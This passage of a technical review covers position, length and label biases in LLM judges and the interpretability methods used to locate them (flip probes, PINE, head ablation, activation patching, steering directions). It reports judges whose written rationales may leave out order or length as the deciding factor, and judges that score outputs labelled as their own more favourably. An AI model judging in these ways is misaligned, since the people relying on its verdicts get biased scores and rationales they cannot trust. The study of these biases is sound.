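Real judges can come close to this case. Brocai and Becker counted which position won when a verdict flipped. For GPT-5.4-mini, the first position won 97% of the flips on school texts and 3% on student essays. If stable verdicts were split evenly between the two positions, the initial choice alone would predict flips with an AUROC of about 0.735 on either dataset, but choosing the first position would predict a flip on school texts, while choosing the second would predict one on student essays.

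Shaik and colleagues therefore also made a choice-matched comparison, in which flipped and stable pairs share the same initial choice. The predictor in the example would fall to 0.5 on this test, because it would assign the same score to every pair. The combined baseline already includes the initial choice but may not account for it fully. For instance, low confidence might predict a flip only when the judge has picked the first answer, and a baseline that only adds up its inputs would miss this. Matching holds the choice fixed, so any remaining ability to predict flips must come from something else about the pair or the judge's processing of it.

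### Repeated orders and new data

The flip label also counts random changes in the verdict as effects of order. The highest flip rate is 50.4%, so the flip rates alone can't rule out pure noise. Shaik and colleagues addressed this problem with a repeated-order control, in which the judge evaluates a pair twice with the answers in the same order.

The control is especially relevant to Llama-3.1-8B. The position-bias study *Judging the Judges* repeated each prompt three times with random sampling and measured how often each judge gave its most common verdict. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.75 on one benchmark and 0.79 on another, compared with more than 0.95 for the most capable judges. A quarter of its outputs on the first benchmark were errors, such as verdicts in the wrong format, which makes the 0.75 figure less reliable.

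A judge that always gives the same verdict on an identical prompt may still be sensitive to changes other than answer order. If the two answers are nearly tied, slightly rewording the instructions could also change the winner. A follow-up could test whether the probe's score predicts changes after rewording too. If it does, the probe detects fragile verdicts in general, not just sensitivity to position.

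Shaik and colleagues also applied the JudgeBench probes, without refitting or recalibrating them, to 1,802 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions in eight categories. The probes predicted flips with AUROCs of 0.685 to 0.853. MT-Bench's questions and answer style are quite different from JudgeBench's, so this is good evidence that the probes had not learned which JudgeBench subjects produce flips.

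Many of the 1,802 comparisons in the transfer test share a question, so they provide less evidence than 1,802 independent comparisons would. AUROC measures only ranking, so a cutoff chosen on JudgeBench might still flag far too many or too few MT-Bench pairs. The study also reports no baseline combining confidence, logits and lengths on MT-Bench. That baseline might have transferred equally well, in which case the extra information found on JudgeBench would have added nothing on MT-Bench.

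### The missing baseline: the written reasoning

None of the baselines uses the reasoning that the judge wrote before its verdict, although attention heads can carry information from that reasoning to the decision position. If the judge wrote that both answers are reasonable but the first is slightly clearer, a person could guess from the word "slightly" that the verdict might change if the answers were swapped. The probe may predict the flip from an internal summary of the same words.

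Radharapu and colleagues describe this possibility in their own probes, which predict whether a judge's verdict is correct. They asked judges to express uncertainty before the verdict so that the probes could draw on "linguistic hedging signals" as well as internal representations. The source of the information didn't matter for their purpose, which was to estimate confidence with little compute, but it does matter if the aim is to learn something that the rationale leaves out.

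*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) states that a probe is evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats a classifier trained on the text. This rule is useful, but the classifier needs to read all the text the model has processed when the probe is applied. *Why2Speak* compared its probes with a classifier that read only the prompt. The probes had a modest advantage before the model reasoned and a much larger one afterwards, but the larger advantage could come from the reasoning text, which the classifier did not read.

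*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter comparison. The study used probes on models' activations during story writing to predict the types of upcoming events, and gave text-based predictors exactly the text written up to the point of each activation. The probes could predict event types at least four events ahead, but they significantly beat both of the main text-based predictors only for the next event. Without that comparison, the longer-range predictions would have seemed to rely on information available only inside the model.

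Two other studies show how widely the result of such a test can vary. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) predicted from the first step of a mathematical solution whether the final answer would be wrong. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) predicted whether a response gave in to a user who had objected to a correction or to a neutral position. Both studies trained a simple classifier on the words of the same text.

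| Study | Target | Model | Word classifier, AUROC | Probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Wrong final answer | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Baez and colleagues | Giving in on a fact | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Baez and colleagues | Giving in on an opinion | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Baez and colleagues | Giving in on a fact | Gemma-3-12B | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Baez and colleagues | Giving in on an opinion | Gemma-3-12B | 0.91 | 0.93 |

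Yuan and colleagues' probe captured a good deal of information that the classifier did not get from the words. In the Gemma rows, the probe added almost nothing. Flip prediction could resemble either case. It beats the existing baseline by at most 0.113, a margin small enough that a classifier reading the judge's reasoning might eliminate it.

The missing test would take little work because the researchers already have the text. They could train one classifier on word counts and another on text embeddings, using the same splits as the probe. They could also record an activation at the end of the prompt, before the judge has written anything. A probe that predicted flips from that activation could not be relying on the judge's written reasoning, though it might still rely on features of the question and answers.

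If the text classifier did as well as the probe, users of commercial judges could get the same warning without access to activations. That result would also mean that the rationale contains signs of an unstable verdict, even if it never mentions order. If the probe clearly did better, that would support the claim that activations contain information the rationale omits, but not conclusively, because a better text classifier might find what a simple one had missed.

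### Close calls and a preference for one place

The flip label is also 1 in two different situations. As in the earlier analysis of the swap test, a verdict flips when p, the judge's preference for the first place, is larger in magnitude than q, its preference for answer a on content. With q = 0.1 and p = 0.2, the judge barely distinguishes the answers, and a small preference for the first place decides the verdict. With q = 1.5 and p = 2, the judge clearly prefers answer a on content, but a very strong preference for the first place overrides this when b comes first. The judge's rationale would exaggerate a small difference between the answers in the first case, and could omit the preference for the first place that outweighed a large difference in the second.

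Both situations occur in practice. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) separated the effect of content from the effect of place in this way on 500 comparisons per judge. On identical inputs, the average preference for the first place was +0.89 for a Nemotron judge and −0.33 for DeepSeek and Qwen judges, which leaned toward the second. Brocai and Becker's Gemma-3-4B judge flipped on 91% of the closest quarter of school-text pairs and 54% of the most distant quarter, always in favor of the first place. GPT-5.4-mini flipped mostly on close pairs, so its preference for one place seems to act mainly as a tiebreaker.

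A judge's preference for the first or second answer can also change with the dataset. Llama-3.1-8B favored the first answer in *PRIMEAPE*. In *Judging the Judges*, it had almost no preference on MT-Bench and favored the second answer on a software-development benchmark. A probe that had learned only a fixed preference for one position would probably transfer badly across such datasets, so the successful transfer to MT-Bench makes it somewhat more plausible that the probes detect close calls. This evidence is indirect, however, and the study does not report how many flips went in each direction.

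The verdict logits from both orders would allow a more direct test. Let m₁ = p + q be the margin in favor of the first position when a comes first, and m₂ = p − q the margin in favor of the first position when b comes first. Then p = (m₁ + m₂)/2 and q = (m₁ − m₂)/2. A researcher could train one probe to predict p and another to predict the size of q. If only the second probe worked, the flip probe would mostly be measuring how close the pair was.

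### Prediction without causal use

Shaik and colleagues conclude only that the information can be decoded. Swapping the answers changes the verdict, but that doesn't show that the judge uses the direction the probe reads.

Yuan and colleagues found this gap with their error probe. Removing the probe's direction during generation improved accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and replacing activations with those from a correct solution reduced the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 65% to 35%. They concluded that the signal was diagnostic but not causal. The second experiment is weak evidence for this because the edit may have disrupted the model's output, which would hide any benefit. Together, though, the results show that a probe can predict errors accurately without providing a useful way to correct them. Experiments that switch off particular attention heads give more direct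 evidence about what causes position bias.

A flip prediction also cannot show which of the two verdicts was decided by order, and neither can the swap test. Even a probe that predicted every flip correctly could only help choose which pairs to judge twice. It would not show whether order had decided the verdict already given.

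## Tracing position and length bias to internal components

The probe that Shaik and colleagues trained can predict that a verdict depends on order, but it doesn't identify which parts of the judge cause this dependence. To find those parts, researchers have worked out where order enters a transformer's computation, then switched off or replaced the suspected components to see whether the bias shrinks.

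### How order enters the computation

Most operations in a transformer do not depend on token order. The MLPs, the normalization steps and the projections that prepare vectors for attention process each token separately, so the same vector produces the same output at any position. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, conclude that position bias can enter through only two components, the causal mask and the position encoding.

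The causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so an answer's activations depend on whether the other answer comes before it. The position encoding also makes attention depend on token positions. The most common kind, rotary position embedding (RoPE), rotates each token's query and key vectors by an angle proportional to the token's position, so the attention score between two tokens depends on the distance between them. Swapping the answers changes each answer's distance from the decision position.

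The causal mask tends to favor early text, and Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain mathematically why in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. For example, if each of three tokens divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it, the third token's vector is an equal mix of all three after one layer. The second layer averages three vectors that all contain the first token, so the third token's vector becomes 61% first token, 28% second and 11% third. Wu and colleagues prove that with attention alone, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added.

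Real models do not collapse in this way. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga et al., 2026) explains why by including the residual stream, which preserves part of each token's own vector. If each layer in the example keeps half of the old vector and takes half from attention, the shares after two layers are 32%, 24% and 44%, so the first and last tokens count for more than the middle one. A position encoding that favors nearby text gives the end even more influence. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, this theory reduced the average distance between predicted and measured influence from 0.62 to 0.09.

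Both theories describe how much influence each position has, not which answer wins. An answer with more influence could lose because its errors also carry more weight. Still, the mask and the encoding have opposing effects, so it is not surprising that judges favor different positions. In Wang and colleagues' tests, larger models tended to favor the first answer and smaller ones the second.

### Making the verdict independent of order

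Wang and colleagues' method, PINE (position-invariant inference), changes both components without retraining the model. It lets the two answers attend to each other, while tokens within an answer still attend only to the earlier tokens of that answer. It also replaces the positions given by the prompt. When a token in one answer attends to the other answer, PINE treats the token's own answer as the last one. When a token after both answers attends to them, PINE calculates how much attention each answer would receive without position encoding, then places the one with more attention closer to the token.

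None of these rules uses the original order, so induction shows that the verdict must be the same in both orders. A token's starting vector depends only on the token, and if the vectors entering a layer don't depend on the order of the answers, neither do the vectors leaving it. The proof requires both changes in every layer and head, and it doesn't rule out a preference for a label. In Wang and colleagues' example, the letters "A" and "B" move with the answers, so a judge that favors the letter "A" could still favor it.

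The study reports that PINE raised accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points in most cases on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with a known better answer. The baseline is ordinary judging with the answers in random order, and its reported accuracy is oddly low. If the correct answer is equally likely to come first or second, accuracy should be close to the average of the judge's accuracy in those two cases. The table shows that average alongside the reported figures, all in percent.

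| Judge | Correct answer first | Correct answer second | Average of the two | Random order, as reported | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 78.3 | 73.6 | 76.0 | 66.8 | 76.7 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 83.0 | 68.7 | 75.9 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 90.0 | 73.0 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 91.3 |

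Compared with the average, PINE gains less than 1 point for two of these judges and between 3 and 7 points for three others. It loses almost 7 points for Qwen1.5-72B, a model that Wang and colleagues suspect was poorly trained. PINE takes about twice the ordinary run time, so the most useful comparison is with running the judge in both orders and averaging, which takes about as long. PINE beats averaging on the reasoning pairs by 4.4 points for Llama-3-8B and 4.8 for Qwen1.5-7B, but on the full benchmark by only 0.8 and 0.2.

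Fixing one bias can create another. PINE decides which answer to place closer by averaging attention over each answer's tokens. When Wang and colleagues summed the attention instead, longer answers scored higher, and the position bias turned into a length bias that swap tests would not have detected.

Later work has tried to achieve order-independence with less computation. *RoToR* (2025) finds that PINE gets much worse as the number of documents grows, and proposes a faster way to assign positions. *Set-LLM* (2025) builds order-independence into the model's architecture.

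### Layers and heads in pairwise financial choices

PINE removes position bias without identifying the components that produce it in an ordinary model. Dimino, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Positional Bias in Financial Decision-Making*, looked for those components in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Their task is simpler than judging answers: the model chooses which of two companies is the better investment on a criterion such as growth or risk. They tested every ordered pair from a set of 18 large US technology and media companies, using ten criteria, two wordings and four instructions about investing style, and running each combination three times, for a total of 73,440 choices.

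The researchers measured how much more likely a model was to choose a company when the prompt named it first. With a neutral instruction and the first wording, the smallest model's typical shift was 62 to 83 percentage points, depending on the criterion. The largest model's was at most 8 points in either direction on nine criteria, but 28 points on risk. Asking the largest model to act as a conservative adviser shifted its choices on growth 49 points toward the company named second, so its apparent neutrality depended on the prompt.

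To find where the bias arises, Dimino and colleagues projected the residual stream at each layer and token onto the two companies' ticker symbols. They call this direct logit attribution, but it is closer to a logit lens, because it decodes the whole residual stream rather than one component's contribution. The preference was strongest in layers 12 to 24 of the two smaller models and layers 32 to 48 of the largest.

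They also set attention heads to zero one at a time and measured the change in the difference between the tickers' logits. The heads with the largest effects under one wording overlapped by 40 to 46% with those under the other. Each list contained about a tenth of the heads, so two random lists would have shared far fewer. They name five "universal positional bias heads" in each of the smaller models and 13 in the largest. Those 13 are in layers 25 to 36, and six of them come before the layers they had identified with the projection.

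The evidence that these heads cause position bias in particular is weak. On any one prompt, a head's score combines a preference for a position with a preference for a company. Averaging the score over both orders of the companies would separate the two, but the study doesn't describe doing this when it ranks the heads. It also reports no comparison with randomly chosen heads and leaves activation patching to future work.

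Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, shows why such controls matter. Huang ranked the heads of GPT-2 small, an early language model, by how much their removal hurt a word-copying task, then tested the top five on new examples. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for random heads from the same layers. The heads clearly mattered for copying, but removing them also hurt an unrelated arithmetic task. The first run gave only suggestive evidence that they were more specific to copying than random heads, and a larger repeat gave even weaker evidence. The heads that Dimino and colleagues found may likewise matter for choosing between companies in general.

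Huang also found a programming mistake that is easy to make. An attention block mixes the outputs of its heads before it returns a result, so zeroing a slice of that result does not remove an individual head. On the copying task, the faulty and correct methods produced top-five lists with no heads in common.

### The depth at which activations determine the verdict

In larger experiments, Mukherjee and Sitaram edited the activations of 41 judges with public weights while the judges processed pairs of answers. They first asked how far through the network the activations begin to determine the verdict.

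The researchers ran the judge on each pair in both orders. They then copied the residual stream at the decision position from the swapped run into the original run, ran the remaining layers, and recorded whether the verdict changed. They repeated this at ten depths. A judge's causal decision depth is the shallowest depth at which the patch changed the verdict on more than half of its pairs.

An early patch usually has little effect because later attention heads can still read the answers in their original order and restore the original verdict. Once the decision position has collected the information that determines the verdict, a patch carries the other run's choice through to the output. This happened at a median depth of 58% of the way through the network, while a lens could first decode the final verdict at a median of 91%. In a judge with 40 layers, these depths correspond to roughly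 layers 23 and 36. The patching effect appeared first in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements.

The difference probably arises because middle layers represent the choice in a form that later layers can use but the unembedding cannot decode. For example, a direction at layer 23 might represent "the second answer is better", and a later MLP might turn it into the letter B. A researcher who saw no preference with a lens at layer 25 could wrongly conclude that the judge had not yet computed a choice.

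The estimates for individual judges are rough because each rests on only 8 to 12 pairs. With eight pairs, five changed verdicts meet the criterion and four do not, so a single pair can move the estimate to another depth. The tested depths are also about four layers apart in a 40-layer model. The median was stable across three random seeds, and the gap between 0.58 and 0.91 is about three grid steps, so the general ordering is more reliable than either number. Two judges have no estimate because no depth met the criterion.

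The measure also gives little information about pairs on which position bias decides the verdict. If a judge writes "A" in both orders, copying its final activations from one run to the other does not change the verdict. The depth therefore mainly describes pairs on which the judge prefers the same answer in both orders. The depth also varies with the task. When judges scored a single answer against a rubric, the decision formed at 0.9 to 1.0 of the model's depth.

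### Heads that carry position bias

Mukherjee and Sitaram studied position bias more directly by ranking attention heads and ablating the top-ranked ones. This reduced the bias by 33 to 54%, while ablating random heads reduced it by about 3%. Ablating heads chosen on one benchmark reduced the bias by 51% on other benchmarks, so the ranking is unlikely to have merely fitted noise in the first set of pairs. This evidence is considerably stronger than the financial study's because it includes a random-head control and a test on new data.

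Ablations still leave about half or more of the bias in place, which limits their use for checking a rationale. For example, a judge might prefer the second answer by 0.3 on content but add a bonus of 0.8 to whichever answer comes first. It then picks the first answer by a margin of 0.5, so order decides the verdict. If ablation removes 54% of the bonus, the bonus falls to 0.37 and the margin to 0.07. The judge still picks the first answer, so a researcher who relied on this test would wrongly conclude that order had not decided the verdict.

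Ablation might also weaken the judge's response to content. If removing the heads halved both the judge's preference for whichever answer comes first and its preference based on content, the bias measured in logits would halve, but no verdict would change. Random heads are a poor control here because most of them barely affect the logit margin. Reporting the content preference before and after ablation would show whether the heads contribute specifically to position bias.

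### A direction for length

For length, Mukherjee and Sitaram used a direction in the residual stream instead of a set of heads. They trained a linear probe to predict length and took its weight vector as the direction. Projecting this direction out of the activations moved their measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11. Steering along the position and length directions changed the verdict in about 67% of cases. Directions from one judge also shifted the scores of another.

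Removing the length direction did not change how often the judges agreed with human labels. If a verdict depends on content plus a bonus for length, removing the bonus helps only when the remaining content preference is right, and it can make verdicts wrong on pairs where the longer answer is better. Mukherjee and Sitaram conclude that the useful preference has to be read from the activations, and probes do recover human preferences from the same judges.

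A direction that predicts length may represent more than length, because longer answers often contain more detail. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, controlled for this more carefully in five reward models, which give each answer a single numerical score. They had a language model rewrite correct solutions to school mathematics problems, increasing their average length from 171 words to 477. Their length direction is the mean activation over the long versions minus the mean over the short ones. Since both versions solve the same problem correctly, differences in correctness should not contribute to it.

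DeBERTa, an older model, favored long answers, while several newer models, trained on data selected to prevent this, penalized length and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Removing the direction reduced the bias both for and against long answers. On a separate benchmark, the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and answer length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

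This agrees with Mukherjee and Sitaram's finding that a single direction carries much of the length effect and that removing it changes accuracy little. Results for position bias were less consistent. Fein and colleagues found the bias in all five reward models, but removing a position direction reduced it significantly in only three.

These experiments show that length can influence verdicts through a direction researchers can locate. When a judge has a strong length bias, a rationale that never mentions length is therefore suspect. To show that length decided a particular verdict, a researcher would have to remove the direction while the judge compares that pair and check that the winner changes. Even then, the winner might have changed because the removal also took away some legitimate credit for detail.

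### Why attribution and ablation disagree

Direct logit attribution scores a component by how far its own output pushes the judge toward "A" rather than "B". It takes less compute than ablation because it needs no further runs of the model. Mukherjee and Sitaram compared its ranking of components with a ranking by knockout, in which they removed each component and measured the change in the verdict. The rank correlation was only 0.31, and it was below 0.5 for 95% of the judges.

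*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) separates the two kinds of effect involved. A component has a direct effect on the output through what it adds itself, and an indirect effect when later components read its output and respond. The total effect is the sum of the two. Suppose that three components push a judge toward A:

- Head H, in layer 15, brings information about the order of the answers to the decision position, and its output adds 0.1 to the margin for A.
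- An MLP in layer 20 reads that information and adds another 0.5.
- Head K, in layer 35, adds 0.3, and no later component reads its output.

Removing H lowers the margin by 0.6, more than removing the MLP (0.5) or K (0.3), even though H has the smallest direct attribution, at 0.1 compared with 0.3 for K and 0.5 for the MLP. The MLP's entire contribution depends on H, so about 83% of H's effect (0.5 of 0.6) is indirect.

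Real judges resemble this example. Mukherjee and Sitaram estimate that 82% of the biased effect is indirect. Calculated separately, the shares that passed through MLPs and attention were 0.63 and 0.39. Attribution peaked at layer 30, whereas knockout had its largest effect at layer 18. Attribution thus tends to highlight late components that write the verdict and miss earlier ones that supply the information behind it. More careful attribution of the same kind would not help because methods that project activations straight onto the output cannot measure indirect effects, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains.

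The correlation was similar for reward models, at 0.32. An earlier calculation gave about 0.97, which would have meant that attribution was almost perfect for these models, but a check with random components showed that this figure was an artifact.

Knockout and patching can mislead too. If either of two heads is enough to carry position information, removing only one changes nothing, so both appear unimportant. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect patching measures for one component also depends on the state of the others. As a result, patching missed some components of a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 and exaggerated the importance of others. The knockout ranking is better evidence than attribution because it includes indirect effects, but it is not a complete account of causes. Testing groups of heads together, as Mukherjee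 and Sitaram did for position bias, avoids part of the problem.

### Attention maps as explanations

An attention weight shows where a head collects information, but not what that information is or how later layers use it. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested this by changing the weights. They raised attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation in four small models, expecting this to help the models retain context. Attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24% at short distances, but predictions did not improve in two models, appeared to get worse in a third, and changed in both directions in the fourth, with almost no net effect. They measured some of these results at longer distances, where they did not confirm that attention had risen, so the test is less decisive.

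*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found a similar mismatch when models chose from long lists of options. As the lists grew, models in every family shifted their choices toward early positions, although their attention patterns were quite different from one another. Looking at attention alone would not have revealed this shared bias.

A map of a judge's attention therefore can't confirm its rationale. GPT-4, for example, preferred an answer about Japanese business etiquette and cited the answer's advice on dress code. It had to attend to that advice to write about it, whatever decided the verdict, so strong attention there wouldn't show that the advice was the reason. A better test on a judge with public weights would replace the activations for that passage with those from a version of the answer without the advice, and check whether the winner changed. If the same answer still won, and removing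 the position heads made it lose, the evidence would favor answer order over the dress code advice as the reason for the verdict.

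## Stated authorship and popularity labels inside scoring judges

Labels are easier to study than order or length because a researcher can add a line about who wrote an answer, or how many reviewers liked it, without changing the answer. Any difference between the judge's activations with and without the line must then come from the line.

A July 2026 study used this method to look for directions in judges' activations that correspond to such labels, then tested whether moving activations along them changes the score. The judges scored one answer at a time, so answer order did not affect the scores. Earlier work had catalogued the same biases without examining activations. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), for example, covers authority bias, a bandwagon effect (sensitivity to majority opinion) and reactions to identity labels.

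### Fifteen versions of each answer

The researchers drew 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks. These cover school mathematics (GSM8K), school science (ARC-Challenge), graduate-level science (GPQA), general academic subjects (MMLU), biomedical research (PubMedQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), common sense (CommonsenseQA), social reasoning (SocialMaze) and social stereotypes (BBQ). For each question, they randomly picked one of six language models and took its answer. They made 14 variants of that answer, one favorable and one unfavorable for each of seven types of bias.

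One question asks where a man is if he is lying on moss and looking up at trees. The table shows how the researchers altered the answer, "forest", and how each kind of change affected the average score Llama-3.1-8B gave across all nine benchmarks. Without any cue, the average was 5.84 out of 10.

| Bias type | Favorable version | Unfavorable version | Change, favorable | Change, unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
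| Prestige | "GPT-4" before the answer | "GPT-2" before the answer | +0.01 | −0.38 |
| Popularity (bandwagon) | Note that 96% of earlier reviewers rated it highly | The same note with 19% | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Authority | Invented citation | "Citation needed" marks and a note that no source supports the claims | +0.02 | −0.79 |
| Identity (diversity) | Note that an LGBTQ+ advocate provided it | Note that a known extremist provided it | −0.19 | −0.94 |
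| Refinement | Note that it was carefully revised | Note that it is raw AI output no human has reviewed | +0.77 | −0.57 |
| Length (verbosity) | Wordier rewrite | Terser rewrite | +0.16 | −0.60 |
| Sentiment | Detached, technical wording | Exasperated wording | +0.17 | −0.07 |

The researchers tested seven judges: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B. They read activations only in the last three. Most of the internal results come from Llama-3.1-8B. Under the default prompt, the judge had to be strict, give scores of 7 or more only to exceptional answers, and reply with a single number.

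The printed prompts have a slot for the answer but none for the question. If the judges were given nothing else, they often could not check whether an answer was right and had to rely mostly on its reasoning and framing. The cues may therefore have had more influence than they would in ordinary grading.

### Penalties and rewards

Unfavorable cues lowered every judge's average score, by amounts ranging from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. Favorable cues raised it by only 0.02 to 0.24. These gains exclude popularity and identity, the two types whose favorable versions lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores. With all seven types included, Llama-3.1-8B's average gain was 0.07.

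Favorable cues had almost no average effect on GPT-4.1's scores under either the strict prompt or a more lenient one. Unlabeled answers averaged 8.5 under the lenient prompt and 5.3 under the strict one, so a lack of room to raise scores does not explain the asymmetry.

The researchers compare the pattern to negativity bias in people, but the judges may also have been reacting to the presence of a note. Let c be the effect of any note of a given type, and t the additional effect of its content, which raises the score if the note is favorable and lowers it by the same amount if it is not. The two changes are then

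favorable = c + t, and unfavorable = c − t

For the popularity notes, c = −1.01 and t = 0.55, so about two thirds of the 1.56-point penalty would come from having a note about reviewers at all. For refinement, c = +0.10 and t = 0.67, so the favorable note raised the score about as much as the unfavorable one lowered it. The calculation assumes that the two versions are equally strong, but a 19% approval rate could be more surprising than a 96% one. A neutral note stating only that reviewers had read the answer would help separate these explanations.

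As with date and expertise labels, some of these notes could be legitimate evidence. The researchers therefore had graduate students compare 250 pairs of labeled and unlabeled answers for each of four label types (popularity, authority, identity and refinement). On a scale where 3 meant no difference, the average ratings were all between 2.96 and 3.04. However, the students saw both versions together and could tell that the answer was the same, while each judge saw only one version. A person who saw only the version marked as unsupported might also have given it a lower score.

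Favorable labels had clearer effects in other studies. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The judges scored sets of 20 story elements that a language model had picked from a pool of 200, so writing style could not reveal which model had made the selection. A label presented each set as the judge's own selection or another language model's. On average across the judges, the "own" label raised scores by 0.15 points on a 7-point scale compared with unlabeled scoring, and the "other" label lowered them by 0.28. The size of the effect did not depend on whether the label was true.

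Six of the ten judges raised scores for their "own" selections and lowered them for others. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reliably raised scores for their "own" selections but did not reliably lower them for others, while GPT-5.5 reliably lowered scores for others but did not reliably raise them for its "own". Penalties were again larger than boosts on average, but the imbalance was much weaker and did not hold for every judge. In a follow-up on research proposals, the direction of the effect depended on the criterion. Compared with the "other" label, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

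Labels that name an author can also raise or lower an answer's score. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) found that the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written the text. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of literary style, AI evaluators favored passages with a human-author label, even when the alternative label credited an "award-winning AI". *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that both people and language model judges trusted the same text more when it was labeled as human-written.

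Authorship labels do not always have much effect on model judges. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 people and three language models to evaluate comments containing logical fallacies. Labels naming a human or an AI author affected people's judgments, while the models' judgments stayed comparatively stable. This may be because a judge can check the reasoning in a comment, whereas judgments of literary quality are more open to a label's influence.

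### Estimating a bias direction

To look inside the judge, the researchers in the seven-judge study recorded the activation h at the last token before the score, once with the cue and once without, and took the difference:

Δh = h(with cue) − h(without cue)

They kept only the pairs in which the cue had moved the score by at least two points in the expected direction. The simplest estimate of the bias direction is the average of these differences, scaled to length one. They also computed a geometric median, which is less sensitive to outliers, and the first principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most. They used three other methods that don't rely on the pairing to find the boundary that best separates unlabeled answers from the labeled answers whose activations had moved furthest away.

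The three difference-based methods produced nearly identical directions, with cosine similarities of at least 0.93, where 1 means the same direction. The directions from the boundary-based methods were about as similar to one another. Similarity between the two groups was lower, at 0.55 to 0.65, but still far above the near-zero value expected for random directions. All six methods used labeled answers chosen for the same large score changes, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

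A single direction doesn't capture all of the change in activations when a cue is present. In the five types of bias examined, the first principal component accounted for 39 to 47% of the variation in these changes, and the first five together accounted for 84 to 89%. The researchers conclude that each type of bias occupies about 3 to 5 dimensions of a 4,096-dimensional space. Some of the change may not influence the score, and the steering experiments tested only one direction at a time.

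The activation differences for separate types of bias were hard to tell apart at layer 5 of 32 but clearly distinct by layer 25. Activations for labeled answers were mostly far from those for unlabeled ones, whether the label was favorable or unfavorable, which fits the suggestion that they partly reflect the presence of a label. After the researchers aligned the activation spaces of the three open judges, directions for the same type of bias had cosine similarities of 0.47 to 0.62, so a direction from one judge should work only partly in another.

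### Steering in both directions

The researchers then steered the judge along a bias direction while it scored unlabeled answers, to see whether scores would move as if the cue were present. To measure the effect, they sorted the scores from before the edit and those from after it into two lists, each from lowest to highest, and averaged the gaps between them. This average is called the Wasserstein distance, so a distance of 1 means an average gap of one point. As controls, they made edits of the same size along random directions and along directions from the other types of bias. The table shows the results for unfavorable cues in Llama-3.1-8B.

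| Cue | Cue written in the text | Its own direction | Another type's direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Popularity | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Identity | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Refinement | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

The bias directions moved scores 6 to 11 times as far as random ones, so the effect did not come merely from disturbing the model. Directions from other types had about 40 to 45% of the effect of the matching direction, which suggests that the types' influence on the score is partly shared and partly specific to each type.

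The evidence for a separate authority direction looks stronger in the table than it is. The paper describes the swapped test as using principal components at layer 31, but the 1.62 in the authority row comes from a boundary-based direction at layer 30. The best principal component result on authority was 0.84, not much higher than the 0.71 from swapped directions.

Subtracting the matching direction from the activations for labeled answers brought their scores closer to the original ones. On pairs not used to estimate the direction, this closed 54% of the gap for authority, 51% for popularity and 45% for refinement. Having a language model rewrite the answer to neutralize the cue closed only 9 to 15%. The researchers did not compare this steering with deleting the note, because in practice no one marks which text is a misleading cue. Where a user can identify the label, deleting it is the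 obvious remedy and requires no access to activations.

In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) found a clearer separation between cues in models that answered trivia questions. Their prompts attributed the same wrong answer to either a verified source or a user who claimed expertise. In Qwen3.5-27B, removing a direction fitted to the source cue reduced agreement with the wrong source by 70 percentage points and agreement with the wrong user by 17. Removing the user direction reduced agreement with the source by 11 points and with the user by 42. Because each removal mainly affected its own cue, a single deference direction cannot explain the result.

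### How selection affects the steering result

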